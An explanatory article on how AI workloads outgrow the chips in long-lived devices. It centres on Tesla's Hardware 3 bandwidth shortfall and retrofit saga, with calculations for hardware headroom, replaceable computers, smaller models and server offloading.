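Hardware researchers were already warning in 2018 that networks were outgrowing the chips in small devices. The best image classifiers needed 1.4 billion operations per picture in 2012, and one leading design of 2014 needed 38 billion. Over those two years, the share of pictures whose correct label was not among a network's five best guesses fell from 16.4% to 7.3%. Chips were not improving fast enough to meet the growing demand. Their speed per square millimeter depended heavily on smaller transistors, and the energy needed to read a bit from DRAM had stopped falling after 2015. A bigger chip would have cost too much and drawn too much power. The researchers expected compression and specialized circuits only to delay the widening of the gap between what networks needed and what chips could do.

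Their concern about memory has held up better than their concern about arithmetic. By 2019, a network with as many operations as the 2012 classifier made fewer than half as many errors. Matrix circuits and shorter number formats have since made chips much faster, but memory bandwidth in Nvidia's robot modules has risen only about 10% a year. Tesla also ran into a memory limit.

### Tesla's Hardware 3

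Tesla told buyers as early as 2016 that every car it was making had the hardware for full self-driving. It charged up to $15,000 for the software, according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026). Customers must still supervise the software, called Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla installed a computer called Hardware 3 from early 2019 to early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Electrek reports that roughly 4 million cars have this computer, while Axios reports 3.5 million, or 40% of all Teslas on the road.

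Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, admitted part of the problem on the company's earnings call for the last quarter of 2024. He said Tesla would have to upgrade the Hardware 3 computers of customers who had bought the software, according to Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla.

On April 22, 2026, Musk went further, saying that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD", meaning driving without human supervision (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). He blamed its memory bandwidth, which is one eighth that of its successor, Hardware 4. He called bandwidth the "choke point" for transformers that produce their output one piece at a time. Language models on phones are also limited by memory bandwidth.

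| Computer | Installed in new cars | Working memory | Bandwidth relative to Hardware 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3 | Early 2019 to early 2023 | 8 GB | 1 |
| Hardware 4 | From 2023 | 32 GB | 8 |
| Improved Hardware 4 | Planned for mid-2027 | 64 GB | About 9 |

An eightfold rise in bandwidth over about four years is growth of 68% a year. A designer in 2019 who expected bandwidth to double every four years would have planned for only a quarter of the level it reached. Average growth rates don't show such jumps, and developers soon write software that depends on the newest computer.

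Tesla has not published measurements that would let outsiders check Musk's explanation, and bandwidth is not the only shortfall, since he said the cameras need replacing too. Hardware 4 may not be sufficient everywhere either. Tesla runs driverless taxis in a few cities, but customers do not yet have the unsupervised software. In April, Musk guessed that they would get it in the fourth quarter of 2026. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, expected it around the second quarter of 2027.

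#### The reduced software

Tesla stopped giving Hardware 3 cars major FSD updates in early 2025, as Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 'Lite' rollout to HW3 cars* recounts. The next major update, V14 Lite, reached the first drivers in late June 2026 and went into wide release on July 21. Tesla made it by distilling the Hardware 4 version. According to EVwire, it lets older cars park, leave a parking space and reverse, and lets the driver choose where to park. The driver must still supervise the car.

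Within two weeks of the wide release, some owners reported that their computers were overheating, and a few reported complete failures. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report* (2026) describes readings of 96°C, above the 90°C at which the car reports a fault. The evidence that V14 Lite caused these problems is weak, although a more computationally demanding model plausibly could. Four owners contacted Electrek, others posted online, and nobody has published a failure rate. The same fault appeared years before V14 Lite, usually because of cooling-system problems, and Tesla has not confirmed a link.

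#### The retrofit

In April Musk offered two remedies to customers who had bought the software. They could trade in their car at a discount for one with Hardware 4, or Tesla would replace the computer and cameras. He said service centers would be too slow for the replacements, so Tesla would need small factories in major cities.

By July the plan had changed. On that month's earnings call, Musk said it would make financial sense "at some point" to upgrade the older cars, but to a newer board than Hardware 4, according to AllMind's transcript. The candidates were the improved Hardware 4 and AI5, neither of which was in production. Tesla plans to put AI5 first into Optimus, its humanoid robot. Musk gave no date or price for the upgrade.

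On the October call, Tesla skipped a shareholder question about when Hardware 3 owners would know whether they could get a free upgrade. The question had ranked fifth by shareholders' votes, and Tesla answered some that ranked lower. Lambert reports that nobody mentioned a retrofit during the call.

Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research estimated that a retrofit would cost $3,000 to $5,000 per car, or $3 billion to $5 billion for 1 million cars. Converting all 4 million would cost $12 billion to $20 billion, compared with the $25 billion or more that Tesla planned to invest in 2026. Probably far fewer owners have a claim. In April, nearly 1.3 million customers were paying Tesla for the software, including owners of newer cars.

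Two courts sided with Tesla in October. A US appeals court ruled that California buyers could not sue as a group because too much depended on what each had seen before buying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether Tesla's statements about its hardware were false, and the case continues. Later that month, a South Korean court rejected a claim by dozens of owners for full refunds, as Claims Journal's *South Korean Court Rejects Tesla Owners' Lawsuit Seeking 'Full Self-Driving' Refunds* (2026) reports.

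With an average life of 13 years, the affected cars will leave the road between about 2032 and 2036. So for up to another decade, Tesla will have to support a computer that it stopped installing in 2023.

### A planning calculation

Suppose a company chooses a chip in 2026, sells the product in 2029 and expects customers to retire it in 2039. If new chips improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years they are g^t times as good as the chosen one. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, new chips will be 1.4³ ≈ 2.7 times as efficient as the chosen one in 2029. They will improve another 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 29-fold while the product is in service, making them about 79 times as efficient as the chosen chip by 2039.

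The table repeats this with slower and faster rates for energy efficiency and memory bandwidth.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Basis for the rate | 2026–2029 | 2029–2039 | Total by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 15% | Low estimate for most devices | ×1.5 | ×4.0 | ×6.2 |
| Efficiency | 20% | Nvidia's robot modules | ×1.7 | ×6.2 | ×11 |
| Efficiency | 40% | Leading data-center chips | ×2.7 | ×29 | ×79 |
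| Efficiency | 55% | Nvidia's top data-center chips | ×3.7 | ×80 | ×300 |
| Bandwidth | 10% | Nvidia's robot modules | ×1.3 | ×2.6 | ×3.5 |
| Bandwidth | 19% (doubling every four years) | AI accelerators up to 2023 | ×1.7 | ×5.7 | ×9.5 |
| Bandwidth | 33% | Nvidia's data-center chips, 2012–2022 | ×2.4 | ×17 | ×41 |

For a robot or a car, the rates based on Nvidia's robot modules are the best starting point. The 55% rate includes the one-time gain from adding matrix circuits, so it is unlikely to last for 13 years, and even 40% would be hard to sustain for that long.

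#### Adding the growth of models

Better chips matter to the owner of an old device only if the software comes to need them. That depends on how much more the product must do and on how much more developers can get out of each parameter:

active parameters needed after t years = N × (q ÷ d)^t

N is the number of active parameters the product needs in 2026. The required capability, measured as the size of a 2026 model that would be capable enough, grows by a factor q each year. The capability of a model of fixed size grows by a factor d each year.

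A robot with a memory bandwidth of 120 GB/s that must generate 20 tokens per second can read at most 120 ÷ 20 = 6 GB of weights for each token, or 12 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Real devices often reach about two-thirds of this limit, which leaves 8 billion. If the robot needs 4 billion active parameters in 2026, that number can double before the hardware is too slow.

Most rows of the table assume a d of 1.3, which is deliberately cautious. Estimates for the skills of language models are far higher. The last row uses 1 because recall of obscure facts has hardly improved at a given size. The values of q are also assumptions.

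| Scenario | q | d | Needed in 2029 | Needed in 2039 | Exceeds 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task never changes and the model stays the same | 1 | 1 | 4 billion | 4 billion | Never |
| Requirements grow as fast as models improve | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4 billion | 4 billion | Never |
| Requirements grow faster than models improve | 1.5 | 1.3 | 6 billion | 26 billion | Around 2031 |
| The robot must recall ever more obscure facts | 1.3 | 1 | 9 billion | 121 billion | Before the first sale |

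Small changes in d reverse the result. In the third scenario, if the capability of models of a fixed size doubled each year instead of growing 1.3-fold, the robot would need only about 0.1 billion parameters in 2039. Nobody can forecast d accurately enough over 13 years to justify choosing a chip from a single estimate of future model size. Finding out which assumptions would make the product fail, and how soon, is more useful.

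The 2026 robot also has to compete with newer ones. If bandwidth grows at the slowest rate in the earlier table, a new robot in 2039 could run a model with about 28 billion active parameters on the same power. Better training doesn't help the 2026 robot close this gap, because the new robot can use better-trained models too, so customers who compare the two will find the old one behind by the full difference in hardware. For customers who only want the old robot to keep doing its job, the maker can still use better training to improve it through updates.

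### Spare memory and bandwidth

The most direct protection is to install more hardware than the first version of the software needs. The company pays for it in every unit, including those that never use it. A simple test compares that cost with the expected cost of a retrofit:

spare hardware pays if its cost per unit < chance of a retrofit × cost of a retrofit

Suppose $500 of extra hardware in each car would have prevented Tesla's problem. The extra hardware would have been worthwhile if the chance of needing a retrofit was above 10% at $5,000 per retrofit, or above 17% at $3,000. This calculation leaves out interest and lost goodwill, and it assumes that the company would install the right hardware.

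Spare memory is expensive during the current shortage. In July, Musk called memory prices "pretty insane" and thanked Micron for setting aside chips for Tesla, according to AllMind's transcript. A smaller company may be unable to buy spare memory on those terms.

A designer can also add the wrong kind of headroom. Twice as much memory would have let Hardware 3 store a larger model, but the computer could not have read its memory any faster. Tesla's improved Hardware 4 will have a similar imbalance. Musk said it would double the memory and raise bandwidth and arithmetic speed by about 10% each. The extra space would suit a mixture of experts or a longer record of what the car has seen, but a dense model that had to run at the same speed could grow by only about 10%.

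If the number of active parameters grows 15% a year, the highest rate consistent with Apple's figures for phones, twofold headroom lasts only five years. At that rate, a product that must last from 2026 to 2039 would need about 6.2 times what it uses at the start.

### Replaceable computers

A company can avoid guessing by making the computer easy to replace. It then buys a second computer only for customers who need one, after chips have improved. If efficiency improves by 20% a year, a replacement made in 2036 would be about six times as efficient as the original.

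If a product's computer will be replaced later, the design has to allow for that from the start, because the new computer must fit the old space, connectors, cooling system and power supply. Nvidia's top robot module drew at most 30 watts in 2018 and 130 watts in 2025, so a robot built around the first could not use the second at full power. It would need a lower-power module from the newer generation, with a smaller gain in speed. In cars and medical devices, the company may also have to repeat safety approvals.

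Other parts can become outdated along with the computer. Axios describes Tesla's upgrade as a partial rebuild of the car, with new cameras and wiring. An independent team kept the original wiring in a 2022 Model 3 and connected a Hardware 4 computer to it through an adapter, according to ZOL's *特斯拉HW3车主民间成功升级HW4，官方付费升级路径仍未落地* (2026). All the 1.2-megapixel cameras still had to be replaced with 5-megapixel ones. The car could be driven and its first new camera worked, but this does not show that the converted car could drive itself.

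The other difficulty is scale. Tesla would have to convert about 3,700 cars every day to finish 4 million in three years. Replaceable modules suit industrial customers better than millions of private owners, because a factory with a few hundred identical robots could have technicians swap the computers during maintenance.

### Smaller models

A developer can also fit new software to old hardware, as Tesla did with V14 Lite. This requires no new parts, and the product benefits whenever researchers find ways to get more from each parameter.

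Phone apps have long depended on this approach. *Machine Learning at Facebook*, from the late 2010s, found that newer phone chips were faster on average but that slow ones were common in every release year. It reports that the company responded by searching for smaller designs, compressing weights and reducing the number of operations, so that its models could run across the whole range of phones. Most of these models ran on the phone's general-purpose processor. Newer language models have made it harder to accommodate the differences between phones.

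Supporting older hardware takes continuing work because each generation needs its own model, tests and fixes, and the number of versions grows as the product ages. Hardware 3 owners waited well over a year for V14 Lite. Koopman told Axios that carmakers will eventually have an incentive to stop updating older cars that still work.

Shrinking a model can also fail for technical reasons. A small model can store fewer facts, and a chip may be unable to run an operation that newer designs depend on, such as attention, which many small NPUs don't support. A general-purpose processor is slower but can run almost any new operation. For a product with a long life, that flexibility may matter more than a higher TOPS figure.

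### Sending hard requests to a server

A device can handle routine requests itself and send difficult ones to a data center, where the company can install new chips and models at any time. The 2026 robot could then use a model from 2039 for part of its work.

The cost of using a server depends on how much the product requests. At $10 per million output tokens, the price of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, a device that requests 20 answers a day of 500 tokens each would cost about $37 a year, not counting input. A robot that needed 20 tokens per second from the server for eight hours a day would cost about $2,100 a year. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen quickly, but a company that sells the product for a single payment must still cover this expense until 2039. If the company closes the service, the product loses the functions that depend on it.

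Connections also fail. Musk complained in July that cellular coverage is poor or absent even in parts of Silicon Valley, and said Tesla was building the Starlink satellite service into its driverless taxi so that cars would not get stuck without a connection. Even a good connection adds delay, so a distant server can't be used to keep a robot balanced or brake a car.

Tesla's plan for Optimus divides the work accordingly. Musk said in April that the robot must be able to do useful work without a connection, just as the car can drive without one. A larger Grok model in a data center would assign it tasks and answer complicated questions, about as often as a manager talks to an employee. In Alvarez's transcript, Musk estimates that Optimus could work for several hours without such direction. Tesla has not yet shown this in general use, but other products also need to fit whatever they require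 for safety on the device itself.

### When a product needs no headroom

Many products have a fixed task. A vibration sensor that detects a failing motor in 2029 can still detect one in 2039, however large the newest models have become.

A larger processor can make such products worse because it costs more and may draw more power. In tests of keyword spotting, a specialized chip used less than a twentieth as much energy per input as one general-purpose microcontroller. The specialized chip is the better choice if the product will never need a different kind of network.

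A small reserve of memory still makes sense. The maker may have to correct errors, retrain the network for a new microphone or add a few commands, and security updates make the program larger. These needs are much easier to estimate than the size of future models, and spare memory equal to perhaps half the amount in use would cover many of them.

Hardware is hardest to choose when the company has not yet defined the product's task. Tesla's Hardware 3 still runs the company's supervised driving software, but it fell short of what unsupervised driving requires, and Tesla sold that function before anyone knew what computer it would need. A company can avoid that risk by selling only what the product can do on the day of sale and treating later improvements as a bonus. If it wants to charge in advance for a future ability, it should include the cost of a replacement computer in the price.
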